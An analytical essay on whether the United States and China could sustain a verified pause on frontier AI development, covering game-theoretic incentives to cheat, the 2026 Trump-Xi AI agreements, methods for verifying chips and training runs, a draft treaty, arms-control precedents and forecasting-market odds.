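Governments can sustain cooperation in a repeated game if another round is likely enough and valuable enough, even if the game won't last forever. Suppose the game has a 1 per cent chance of ending after every round. The probability that it lasts forever is zero, but a government that values the next round at 0.9 times the current one still weights it at 0.891 once the chance of ending is included, well above the 0.5 it needs to keep cooperating.

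The same footnote makes the better point that a player would choose to end the race by winning it, rather than the race ending at random. The reward for cheating would then be the whole prize instead of a single gain of 5. Suppose that winning is worth 100 and that a cheater who fails ends up in an open race, for a total of 14. If restraint is worth 30, as it was at a weight of 0.9, cheating is the better choice when the chance of winning before the rival responds is above about 19 per cent. If winning is worth 1,000, a chance of 1.6 per cent is enough. The essay's case rests mainly on this point about winning, and the calculation supports it for any government that sees a huge prize and little danger in taking it.

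The second argument is that a country could cross the AI threshold in secret, whereas everyone would know within minutes if it had used a nuclear weapon. The writer describes research programmes that look exactly like ordinary AI development or safety research until they cross the threshold.

An agreement can still tolerate some secrecy. If inspectors catch a cheater with probability *q* in each round, restraint holds in the original repeated game when *w*(1 + *q*) is at least 1. At a weight of 0.9, an 11 per cent chance of detection per round is enough. At 0.6, inspectors need a 67 per cent chance, and below 0.5 even perfect inspection is not enough. The essay is right that this becomes much harder near the threshold, where there may be no later round in which to catch a cheater. Inspectors would need to notice the preparations, such as large purchases of chips, and how well they could do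 so is a technical question.

The third argument uses a rule called minimax regret. Regret is the difference between the result of a decision and the result the best decision would have brought. A government that can't estimate probabilities can find the largest regret each choice might cause and pick the choice for which it is smallest. The writer compares the regret of pausing while a rival wins (permanent subordination) with the regret of getting caught cheating (sanctions or military strikes), judges the first to be much larger, and concludes that the government should cheat.

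The first two rows of this table illustrate the argument with invented numbers. The third adds a possibility that the essay's calculation omits.

| What turns out to be true | Result of pausing | Result of racing | Regret of pausing | Regret of racing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rival cheats and wins unless opposed | −100 | 1 | 101 | 0 |
| The rival complies and catches any cheating | 3 | −20 | 0 | 23 |
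| The rival complies, but the cheater's own AI destroys it | 3 | −1,000 | 0 | 1,003 |

With only the first two rows, the largest regret is 101 for pausing and 23 for racing, so minimax regret favours racing. Adding the third row raises the largest regret for racing to 1,003, so the rule then favours pausing. The rule doesn't account for how likely each row is, so its recommendation depends on which disasters one includes. The writer concedes in another footnote that the result is open to dispute if the penalty for cheating is nuclear war or something equally terrible. Pausing is also better than racing in the second and third rows, so the essay is wrong to call it "dominated".

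The fourth argument is that uncertainty about a rival favours racing, even though uncertainty usually favours caution. Someone unsure whether a mountain slope will avalanche can wait, but a government that waits while unsure whether its rival is cheating risks its sovereignty, and the writer thinks it can never know the odds. Each secret advance would also make further progress easier for the cheater. In the stag hunt above, pausing required only a one-in-three chance that the other side would pause too. If pausing alone had a payoff of −100 instead of 0, the required chance would be 98 per cent. The writer is right to demand near certainty when a rival's victory would be irreversible, but racing offers no protection if AI built by either side would destroy both.

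The essay ends with a tentative alternative to a pause, in which American and Chinese companies would develop advanced AI together so that neither country reached the threshold alone. The writer says it may be "a really bad idea".

### The writer's answers to a critic

The commenter who warned that the winner might lose control of its own AI added that a pause could lower this risk by giving researchers time to learn how to control such systems. A government that understood this would have no reason to cheat early.

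The writer replied that the essay takes extinction risk very seriously, but admitted that its model assumes the winner gains something. If winning might bring catastrophe, the prize is "a lottery rather than a clear reward". This concedes much of the argument from regret, which assumed that the penalty for cheating was limited and the prize was safe.

The writer then defended the conclusion with three other arguments. The first was that outsiders couldn't tell whether a pausing country was using its computers for safety research or for cheating, which is the verification problem again. The second was that evidence about whether AI was becoming safer would be ambiguous, so a pause would give people more time to disagree about whether it was working. This doesn't explain why governments would cheat if they remained afraid. The third was that the countries most likely to break a pause would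 be those least concerned with safety. This is a serious warning about what a broken pause could lead to, but it doesn't show that any particular government would break one.

The commenter also pointed out that as researchers learn to build advanced AI safely, the danger that discouraged cheating will fade. In the first example above, states again gain by cheating once the risk of destruction falls below 13 per cent. A successful pause might therefore become least stable shortly before the world could safely end it, so governments would need to agree early on how to end it together.

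### What the American government wants

President Trump's statements fit a deadlock. He answered the September appeals for a slowdown by talking about winning. According to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*, he wrote before meeting Xi Jinping that "Super Intelligence", his administration's term for AI, would be a big topic but that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is". VOA, the American state broadcaster, reports that he went further at the November summit of APEC, a group of Pacific economies, in Shenzhen, China, saying that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology. He called it "almost completely good", with some bad elements that people had to watch. A leader who thinks this probably gives little weight to the risk that winning could be fatal.

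Other statements sound more like a prisoner's dilemma. NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'* quotes the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying in September: "We can't pause on AI. China won't pause." Whether China would pause would be irrelevant if the administration preferred an open race to a joint pause. Trump told CBS that he wasn't against guardrails but didn't want them to leave the United States second to China, according to World Journal's *貝森特：別對美中AI監管抱持幻想*. Taken literally, both men's reasons would be much weaker if China verifiably stopped. But an official who would never agree to a pause could say the same thing, because it is easier to blame a rival than to defend a race.

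Bessent gave a fuller account of American policy in a speech in New York on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes him as expecting the two countries to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". He also said they had agreed on a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents and should have no illusions about their differences. World Journal notes that he did not promise to limit AI development.

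He was clearer about competition ten days later, after returning from Shenzhen. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he calls American laboratories' technological lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. On 16 November, just before the summit, the Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese organisations rent in data centres abroad.

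On this evidence, the administration is in either a deadlock or a prisoner's dilemma in which it sees no hope of a deal it could check. It would behave the same way in both, and only its response to a credible offer of a verified pause would show which one it is in. Neither government made such an offer at the summits. A different president or Congress could also see the game differently, since opinion in Washington isn't uniform. VOA quotes Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the House, as urging Congress to "pause advanced AI development with urgency".

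### What the Chinese government wants

On 14 September, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun responded to the slowdown appeals by warning against "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition", according to *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua. He called on all parties to promote "open and inclusive development of AI for good and for all".

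Some headlines presented this as a rejection of a slowdown, but Forbes' *Kina odbacuje pozive na usporavanje razvoja AI-ja* notes that Guo didn't directly address the proposals. Global Times' *AI development concerns common well-being of all humanity* reports that the question put to him also mentioned Amodei's claim that Chinese AI threatened American security. Guo's remark about confrontation may have been a reply to that.

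China had reason to suspect Amodei's proposal, because he wanted its cooperation while continuing to restrict its access to advanced chips. An editorial in a state newspaper described his plan as holding back Chinese AI to widen the gap, and only then negotiating a slowdown. In the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China’s AI development* (2026), Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asks what cooperation on safety would look like if the United States also denied China the computing power it needs. A pause that froze each country's position would preserve an American lead of about half a year. A Chinese leader might reject such a pause but accept one that also eased the chip controls, so rejecting the first wouldn't prove that China was in a deadlock.

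Chinese leaders talk about the dangers of AI more readily than Trump does. According to Mint, Xi said in Washington that both countries must "ensure that the development of AI is always under human control". The head of China's Ministry of State Security has called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI security risks. These statements suggest that China's government sees some risk in the technology itself.

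China's public statements don't commit it to slowing down. War on the Rocks (2026), an American publication on defence policy, notes that China's latest five-year plan gives AI a central place and calls for the country to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology. Trump said that leaving AI as it was had been "China's position also", but Beijing's own wording is about control and development. China's public position is compatible with either a prisoner's dilemma or a deadlock, and it provides less evidence for deciding between them than the American statements do.

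### The agreements of September and November

Trump and Xi reached their first AI agreement of 2026 at the White House in late September. In accounts quoted by War on the Rocks, the United States said the two countries had established a channel for communicating about incidents and a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November. China said the two countries "can continue their dialogue on AI" and "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI", and that AI must stay under human control. Three days after the White House announced the arrangement, China described the dialogue as a way of advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

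The two leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. VOA reports that no written statement released after the talks included this. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites Xinhua's account, in which Xi said the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. Xinhua's account is broader than Bessent's and contains no specific military rule.

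| Subject | What officials announced | What they left open |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | Exchange views on risks and benefits | Any duty to act on what they discuss |
| Incident channel | Warn each other of serious incidents | Starting date, which incidents count, what information to share |
| Testing | Exchange methods for testing models before release | Whether a failed test must stop a release or further training |
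| Military use | Keep humans involved in major operations | Written terms and any means of checking |

InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) found gaps in what the White House announced about the incident channel. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reports that neither government has explained how the military understanding would work.

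None of these commitments limits the size of a training run or the abilities of a model. Neither government has to report its largest runs to the other, admit inspectors or accept a penalty for cheating. The arrangement doesn't bind other countries. War on the Rocks concludes that the arrangement isn't arms control and compares it to confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that help rivals avoid misunderstandings. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most that US-China relations allow. He says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that cooperation is harder because China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up.

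The two governments found it easier to agree where cheating would gain them little. Neither wants an AI error to start a war, so warning each other about accidents resembles a stag hunt. But a warning may reveal what a country's systems can do, and Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says that how long the channel lasts will depend on how the governments protect such information. The military understanding creates a stronger temptation to cheat. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's armed forces have sought to use AI to decide faster than their opponents. Either side could gain an advantage by removing the human from decisions while the other kept its promise.

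A pause would require much more than this, since each government would have to give up a technology it thinks could decide their rivalry. The incident channel might still make a later agreement easier. Triolo says both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents. Each government would then know more about its own laboratories. If it passed the worst reports to the other government, leaders in both capitals might come to believe that winning the race could be fatal.

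## Judging whether secret state projects could be detected

Many people who call a pause impossible expect that a government would sign the agreement and carry on in secret, perhaps at a military site closed to foreigners. A state can hide a project better than a private laboratory because it can supply electricity without a public record, tell its police not to investigate and threaten anyone who talks. But an agreement can survive some risk of undetected cheating, as the repeated game between two rivals showed. Whether secrecy makes a pause impossible therefore depends on how large a secret project would have to be and how soon others would notice it.

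### How much detection is enough

The online article *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that inspectors don't need perfect security. It makes Wagman's point with a principle from cryptography, that the chance of detection multiplied by the resulting loss only has to match the gain from cheating. If a government would gain 10 by cheating and lose 40 if detected, a 25 per cent chance of detection is enough to cancel the gain.

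Detection methods that are weak individually can be effective together. If five methods each have a 20 per cent chance of exposing a project within a year, and they work independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 67 per cent. A skilled government would lower that figure, because a precaution such as building underground can defeat several methods at once.

Detection must also come early enough for governments to respond. The economist Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, cites an American assessment of the START nuclear treaty that separated three tasks: collecting information, judging whether the cheating mattered, and having countermeasures ready in time. If a forbidden project needs ten months and inspectors find it after four, governments have six months to agree on what the inspectors found and to act. Inspectors must also raise few false alarms, because a government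 may restart its own programme in response to a false accusation.

### Checking chips, data centres and training runs

In the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), scientific advisers call computing power one of the most promising things to check, because developers can't do without it. The table shows which methods inspectors could use now and which ones engineers would still have to develop. It draws partly on *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), in which Scher and Thiergart thought most of the methods they studied needed years of research.

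| What to check | Usable now | Needs development |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Owners' declarations, counts by inspectors, sales records | Chips that report their location and resist tampering |
| Data centres | Satellite pictures, electricity records, intelligence | Reliable ways to find small sites |
| Training runs | Inspectors on site, switching chips off | Checking samples of the work without exposing secrets |
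| Research | Interviews, whistleblowers, resident auditors | AI systems that search code for forbidden work |

Inspectors could visit declared data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave. Future chips could instead exchange signals with servers around the world, and the delays would show roughly where the chips were. A government that extracted a chip's secret key could fake the chip's location, so this method depends on better protection against tampering. Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory than search for secret data centres, partly because developers can now spread a training run over many sites.

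**Data centres.** A large site needs power lines and cooling equipment, and it gives off heat that satellites can detect. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) says that intelligence services could probably find sites with as few as 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The next table combines the paper's judgements with the time each site would need for a forbidden run. Like the paper, it assumes that each chip does 10^15 useful operations a second. It also assumes that each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts including cooling.

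| H100 chips at the site | Power | Could others find it? | Time for 10^24 FLOP | Time for 5 × 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 140 megawatts | Easily | 3 hours | 2 months |
| 10,000 | 14 megawatts | Probably | 1 day | 19 months |
| 1,000 | 1.4 megawatts | Unclear | 12 days | 16 years |
| 100 | 140 kilowatts | With difficulty | 4 months | 160 years |

The last column covers a training run as large as the largest of 2025. A government could complete one within two years only at a site that others would probably find, or at many smaller sites working together. But it could reach 10^24 FLOP at a site that might escape notice, so a strict limit is harder to enforce than a loose one. If training methods kept improving threefold a year, then after three years 1,000 chips could match the largest run of 2025 in about seven months, so secret projects would get easier to hide.

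**Training runs.** At a known data centre, inspectors have to establish that the chips are running existing models instead of training new ones. In one method, the owner logs what each chip does, inspectors rerun a sample of the work to check the log, and the owner then shows that the unexplained chip time is too short for a forbidden run. In 100 days, 10,000 chips provide a million chip-days. A run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 11,600 chip-days, so to rule one out, the log would have to account for nearly 99 per cent of the time. Rerunning the work may also expose trade or military secrets, and both sides would have to trust the computers that inspectors use.

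A simpler method is to slow the connections between chips. Chips exchange far more data when training a model than when answering users' questions. Inspectors could let a group of, say, 128 chips communicate quickly with each other but only slowly with the rest of the building. Scher and Thiergart think this would need only minor changes to existing equipment and no access to anyone's code. If no method gave enough assurance, inspectors could require the owner to keep the chips switched off, which is easy to verify but expensive.

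Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, also concludes that workable approaches exist. He expects severe political trouble over mobile devices in sensitive areas, such as AI-enabled weapons, because armies don't want foreigners to examine them. A pause on large training runs avoids much of this trouble because it doesn't require inspecting such devices, but it would still have to cover military data centres.

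### A draft agreement with exact limits

Scher and colleagues wrote the draft treaty that would make owners register any cluster of more than 16 chips. They are from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded and which wants a halt to the development of superintelligence. Their treaty would last, possibly for decades, until governments judged such development safe.

| Subject | Limit in the draft |
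|---|---|
| Training a new model | Forbidden above 10^24 FLOP |
| Further training of a model that already exists | Forbidden above 10^23 FLOP |
| Training that needs approval and monitoring | Above 10^22 FLOP |
| Chips outside monitored sites | At most 16 H100s, or chips of equal capacity, in one place or network |
| Registering and moving larger clusters to monitored sites | Within 120 days |
| Updating the register | Every 90 days |
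| Notice before moving registered chips | 14 days |

The limit of 10^24 FLOP is about 1/500 of the compute used in the largest training runs of 2025. Scher and colleagues set it low because nobody knows how much training is dangerous and methods may improve. The limit on chips makes the limits on training easier to enforce. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. Sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few individuals would exceed the chip limit by accident.

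An executive council, at first only the United States and China, would oversee a technical body that tracks chips and coordinates inspections. Before any training run above 10^22 FLOP, the developer would hand over its code and data for review. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, and the developer could use only methods on an approved list. Factories would make new AI chips only if inspectors could track them from production to installation. The council could also limit how many chips the world makes each year.

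The draft also restricts research on better ways of training general-purpose models, methods for training across scattered sites, and faster or more efficient AI chips. Officials would decide which of this research to monitor and which to forbid. Each country would need an agency to explain the rules to its researchers and punish those who broke them. Foreign inspectors could interview researchers and place auditors in organisations whose permitted work resembled forbidden work.

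A country that suspected another could request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a site the other may not have declared. The host would have to open the site within 24 hours, and in the meantime others could watch it and search departing vehicles. Each country would face at most 20 such inspections a year.

A serious weakness of this procedure is that the council must approve each inspection unanimously, so either the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory. The draft partly makes up for this by relying on both countries' spies and satellites and by forbidding members to interfere with them. A refusal would also look suspicious. But a government might refuse only to protect a military secret, and its rival would then have to judge without an inspection whether the site hid an AI project.

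The accused country would have 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. The council could then demand more monitoring, make the country give up chips or call for sanctions. As a last resort, members could sabotage a project, seize its chips or bomb its equipment, and the others would agree not to treat this as aggression. Scher and colleagues cite the Stuxnet computer attack on Iran's uranium centrifuges and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran in June 2025. Iran had no nuclear weapons, but an attack on American or Chinese data centres could start a nuclear war. If either country cheated, the other would therefore be more likely to resume its own development than attack.

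Scher and colleagues think their scheme would have been technically sufficient in 2025, though governments lacked the political will to adopt it. They warn that it could become insufficient as methods improve, chips spread and AI systems take over more of the research. The tables above support their confidence about finding very large secret runs, but not about finding every run just above 10^24 FLOP.

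### What inspectors could learn about research

Even if chips are restricted, a few people might discover a way to train AI with far less computing power. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) asks whether inspectors could catch them. He cites a study of the new techniques behind two large models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For about half of those techniques, the inventors had used the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every group of chips that small in the world.

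Small experiments often mislead, so a secret project to build a frontier model would need to test its ideas at larger scale. That takes more chips and staff, which gives inspectors a better chance of noticing it. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people are able to advance frontier AI, few enough for governments to keep in touch with many of them.

He lists 28 mechanisms, not all of them ready for use and some perhaps undesirable. Several have worked elsewhere:

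- **Whistleblowers** could receive money and asylum for their families. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices financial markets, gives informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010.
- **Resident auditors** could work inside AI organisations, as American nuclear inspectors have done at power plants since 1978.
- **Interviews and searches** could uncover notes and experiment records, which researchers need to keep for their own use.

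Other mechanisms need more work. An AI system could search a company's code for forbidden methods without showing the code to foreign inspectors, but the inspectors would need proof that it had seen all the code and that nobody had tampered with it. Lie detectors are too unreliable to settle a case, although a suspicious result might justify a closer look.

Scher also expects a ban to discourage work that inspectors would never find. He guesses that effort on frontier research would fall to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, because investors would withdraw and most researchers would obey the law, but he calls the figure speculative. If progress fell in proportion to effort, a decade of illegal research at a tenth of the earlier level would produce about as much as one normal year, though a single brilliant idea could make that estimate too low.

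AI systems that do research would make secret projects harder to detect. A project with human researchers has to recruit people who might talk, whereas a government can copy AI systems, and small ones may run on ordinary computers. On the other hand, monitoring everything an AI system does raises fewer objections than monitoring a person that closely.

### Why the time for a response shrinks

A pause may become harder to protect the longer it lasts, even if both governments obey it. Gan argues that companies would keep installing chips to serve customers while training was paused. A government that cheated in the second year would therefore start with more computing power than one that cheated on the first day, and would catch up sooner.

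His model has a leader and a follower six months behind. The follower advances partly through its own research and partly by learning from the leader. At first, learning from the leader supplies 81 per cent of its progress. If the leader stops, the follower has less to learn from it as the gap narrows, so catching up takes 12 months.

A simplified version of the model gives the catch-up time as

T = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a),

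where G is the gap in capability, a is the speed of the follower's own research, and δ is the share of the gap it closes each month by learning from the leader. More computing power raises a, which shortens T although G stays the same. In the full model, the amount of compute doubles every six months and research capacity doubles every year. The follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.6 after one year and 5.7 after two. Detection after ten months would be in time at the start but too late a year later.

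Gan then asks whether both governments would still want the agreement. In his example, a joint pause is worth 2.5 to each, successful cheating 3.2, and an open race 1.0. If the other side discovers the cheating in time, the cheater ends up in the open race. If p is the chance of timely discovery, cheating is worth p × 1.0 + (1 − p) × 3.2, which is no more than the value of the pause when p is at least 32 per cent.

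As the catch-up time shrinks, inspectors must work faster to keep p at 32 per cent, which costs more. Gan assumes that monitoring expected to discover cheating *m* times a month costs each government 27*m*. A joint pause is worth 1.5 more than a race, so neither government will accept a rate above about 0.056 expected discoveries a month. At that rate, reaching 32 per cent takes 6.9 months. The follower's catch-up time falls below 6.9 months in month 18.9 of the pause, and after that the required monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth.

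| Case | Last month in which the agreement is worthwhile |
|---|---|
| Main example | 18.9 |
| Governments take one month to respond | 14.8 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never worthwhile |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same amount of safety research and verify it | 25.5 |
| Equal countries, where a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |

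The main example is a 36-month pause. If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement holds until month 31.8, when too little time remains for a cheater to catch up before the planned restart.

Gan chose the values of winning and losing and the cost of monitoring himself, and he says the dates aren't estimates of how long a real treaty would last. He assumes that inspectors never raise a false alarm and that a government can restart quickly when they find something. He fixes the time for responding to a cheating leader at 12 months. He also treats being overtaken as decisive, although in one of his calculations the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the final level of AI first. When he uses the much higher risks of catastrophe from the scenario behind his model, the agreement is worthwhile only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

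A more important assumption for inspectors is that the follower's secret project gains from growing compute just as its open programme would. If inspectors had found and monitored nearly all the country's chips, a secret project would gain only from chips it managed to hide. But it might not need many. In Gan's example, the follower's own research achieves only what the leader could with 1.7 per cent of its compute, and most of the follower's early progress comes from learning what the leader already knows.

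### What this means for Plan A

Gan's work responds to Plan A, a scenario in *AI 2040* by the AI Futures Project, a research group. The group recommends that the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause when AI reaches the level of top human experts in 2035, and restart in 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) calls the proposal a "verified slowdown" and quotes Larsen, who co-wrote the plan, as wanting development to take "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year.

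Five years is more than three times the 18.9 months in Gan's main example. He doesn't calculate a date for Plan A, and his example begins at an earlier stage, when AI can automate machine-learning engineering. But simply announcing a longer pause doesn't help in his model. When he doubled the pause to six years in a variation with slower AI progress, the agreement still stopped being worthwhile after about 19 months. A five-year pause would need much cheaper monitoring, larger benefits from cooperation or slower growth in compute.

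Slower growth in compute could make a large difference. Gan's formula for two equal countries gives 12.4 months when compute doubles every six months and a 12-month lead is decisive, but it would give about 60 months if compute doubled only every three years. The limit on chip production in Scher and colleagues' draft could therefore keep a long pause stable, but it would cost more because companies would have fewer chips for permitted uses.

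Under Plan A, inspectors would also count chips, training would take place only in audited data centres, and companies would publish their research. Each country would install monitoring devices in the other's facilities and place its newest computers where the other could reach them if the deal collapsed. Either could then respond to cheating without bombing the other's home territory.

The Plan A team also worked through a case in which China builds a secret project beneath a hydroelectric dam, and concluded that the project would probably fail. *Additional research for Plan A* describes the team's modelling of such projects as a best guess and says that team members had different intuitions. A critic's essay, also titled *AI 2040*, objects that the plan explains how governments would see all the computing but not how they would make decisions. Without an agreed procedure, two governments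 with the same evidence could spend the time they had to respond arguing about it.

### The record on nuclear weapons

In March 1963, President John F. Kennedy said he feared that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. There are nine today. When the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968, five countries had tested nuclear weapons: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea have also acquired and kept them, though Israel probably had them before the treaty took effect. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them.

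Scholars disagree about how much credit the treaty deserves. The political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu found in 2016 that countries that ratified it were less likely to seek nuclear weapons, even after accounting for uninterested countries' greater readiness to ratify. Others give more credit to American protection and pressure. Japan and West Germany could do without nuclear weapons because the United States promised to defend them. South Korea dropped a weapons programme in the 1970s under American pressure, and Taiwan closed one in 1988 after a senior nuclear scientist who had been informing the CIA left the country. The historian Francis Gavin (2015) describes treaties, alliances, sanctions and threats as parts of one American strategy, which makes their effects hard to separate.

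If the Non-Proliferation Treaty worked mainly because of American power, it shows that the United States and China could keep smaller countries in a pause, but it gives little evidence of whether they would keep to one themselves. It also let the five existing nuclear powers keep their weapons, whereas a pause would restrain the countries leading in AI. The START treaty of 1991 is a better precedent for restraining the leading countries. The United States and the Soviet Union each accepted a limit of 6,000 deployed warheads, and inspectors made hundreds of visits in the first few years. But missiles and bombers are easier to count than operations inside a computer.

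Nuclear inspectors have a mixed record. Before 1991, they regularly visited Iraq's main nuclear centre without discovering the secret weapons programme, partly because they checked only the materials and buildings that Iraq had declared. Governments responded in 1997 with stronger rules that let inspectors look for undeclared work. In North Korea, inspectors noticed in 1992 that the country's account of its plutonium was false. North Korea refused a special inspection, left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Other governments didn't prevent the test, despite more than ten years' warning.

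Four new nuclear powers in more than half a century is far better than Kennedy feared, but a similar record for AI would be a poor result for people who think that one superintelligent system could kill everyone. Scher and colleagues make this point, so their draft goes further than the nuclear treaty by allowing force. Gan's calculation raises the same difficulty. A 32 per cent chance of detection may deter a government that weighs its gains and losses, but a government that cheated anyway would escape detection 68 per cent of the time.

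### Biological and chemical weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975 without inspectors. The Soviet Union, which had helped sponsor the treaty, secretly expanded its biological weapons programme until the programme employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. American officials were suspicious but didn't learn the size of the programme until a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992.

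This is the strongest precedent for the claim that a great power would cheat, and it shows how long thousands of people can keep a secret when speaking out means prison or exile. Biological work is particularly easy to disguise because a laboratory can use much of the same equipment for weapons and vaccines. Similarly, the same AI chips can serve customers or train a forbidden model, but a large training run needs far more electricity than a germ laboratory.

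The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997 with a permanent body of inspectors. Its members declared 97 production facilities and more than 70,000 tonnes of chemical agents, and by July 2023 they had destroyed all of the declared agents. That record is much better than the biological treaty's, but inspection may not be the only reason. Most armies had come to regard chemical weapons as less useful than other arms, so they lost little by giving them up, whereas no government sees advanced AI that way.

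Any member of the chemical weapons treaty can demand a challenge inspection of another member, and the accused country can't refuse. Only a three-quarters vote of the treaty's executive council can stop an inspection, whereas a single veto could stop one under Scher and colleagues' draft. Yet no country has ever demanded one. Diplomats have worried that the accused country would retaliate, or that inspectors would find nothing and seem to clear a guilty government. A pause agreement that relied on challenge inspections would need to make them routine, for example by requiring a certain number each year whether or not any country was under suspicion.

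Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals and let an international mission remove them, but it kept some back. In April 2017 a sarin attack killed dozens of people in the town of Khan Shaykhun, and UN and chemical weapons investigators concluded that the Syrian government was responsible. Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed an extension of the investigators' mandate in the Security Council.

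## Reading a low probability of a pause

Many people who call a pause impossible mean only that it is extremely unlikely. They may accept that governments could stop the companies and catch most secret projects, but expect that none will try. To judge such a claim, a reader needs to know who estimated the probability, what event they were estimating, and the date by which it would have to happen.

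### Forecasts about governments

Several websites publish probabilities for political and technical events. On Metaculus, volunteers estimate the chance of an event, and the site scores their accuracy. On Manifold, people bet play money, and the price of a bet serves as the probability. Kalshi and Polymarket work the same way with real money.

The questions on Metaculus and Manifold differ in how close they come to a global pause. Metaculus' *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024) covers any treaty that controls or monitors AI development, so one that only required both countries to report their training runs could qualify. Metaculus' *Will an international AI regulatory agency, like IAEA* (2023) is about a body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors visit nuclear sites. Manifold's *AI Singularity (props)* includes a bet on a signed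 agreement to restrict frontier research because of extinction risks. Another Manifold market comes closest to a global pause, since it requires a formal halt above some threshold, with serious enforcement. Manifold's *Will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic announce a pause on large training runs* is about companies, but it links to a market on whether an international pause will be in effect on a particular day.

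| Event | Site | Date of forecast | Participants | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US and China are party to a treaty that controls or monitors AI development | Metaculus | July 2025 | – | 19% by 2030, 30% by 2035, 40% by 2040 |
| An international agency oversees the most powerful AI before 2030 | Metaculus | December 2024 | 69 | 50% |
| International pause on large training runs in effect on 1 January 2028 | Manifold | February 2025 | – | 5% |
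| At least the US and China sign an agreement restricting frontier research before 2027 | Manifold | March 2026 | 10 | 6% |
| Enforced international moratorium on frontier development before 2034 | Manifold | March 2026 | 9 | 23% |

Every figure in the table predates the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face and the appeals for a slowdown that followed, so none of them gives the odds at the end of that year. The Manifold markets are tiny, and one confident trader can move the price in a market of nine people. Traders also have little reason to correct a price that is somewhat too high. Someone sure that there will be no moratorium before 2034 could bet against one at 77 cents on the dollar, but would earn only 30 per cent over nearly eight years.

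A treaty that imposes a pause must be less likely than one that only controls or monitors AI, so its chance by 2030 is below 19 per cent on the Metaculus figures. But the two governments could pause without a treaty by passing similar national laws. The dialogue described in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) would not meet the terms of any question in the table, because it does not control or monitor AI.

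Expert panels have produced less usable evidence. In 2023 Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute held a two-day workshop for about 20 professional forecasters and AI specialists. They were pessimistic about a treaty that included the United States and China. On average, only five or six people answered each question, and the organisers warned that the estimates had "low to moderate resilience", meaning that new information could easily change them. Other experts give no number. The full title of the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) also advises readers not to count the two leaders out, which could fit a probability of either 5 or 40 per cent.

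These forecasts support the claim that a pause is unlikely within a few years, but not that it has almost no chance, because even the lowest figure is one in twenty.

### A forecast about companies, and what happened next

A forecast is easier to learn from once its deadline has passed. Metaculus' *Will OpenAI, Google DeepMind, or Anthropic announce that they are pausing all* (2024) asked whether one of those laboratories would announce a halt to all training runs "above a certain size for safety reasons" before 2026. In mid-2025, 85 forecasters put the chance at 2.5 per cent, with the middle half between 1 and 5 per cent. None of the three laboratories announced such a halt before the deadline.

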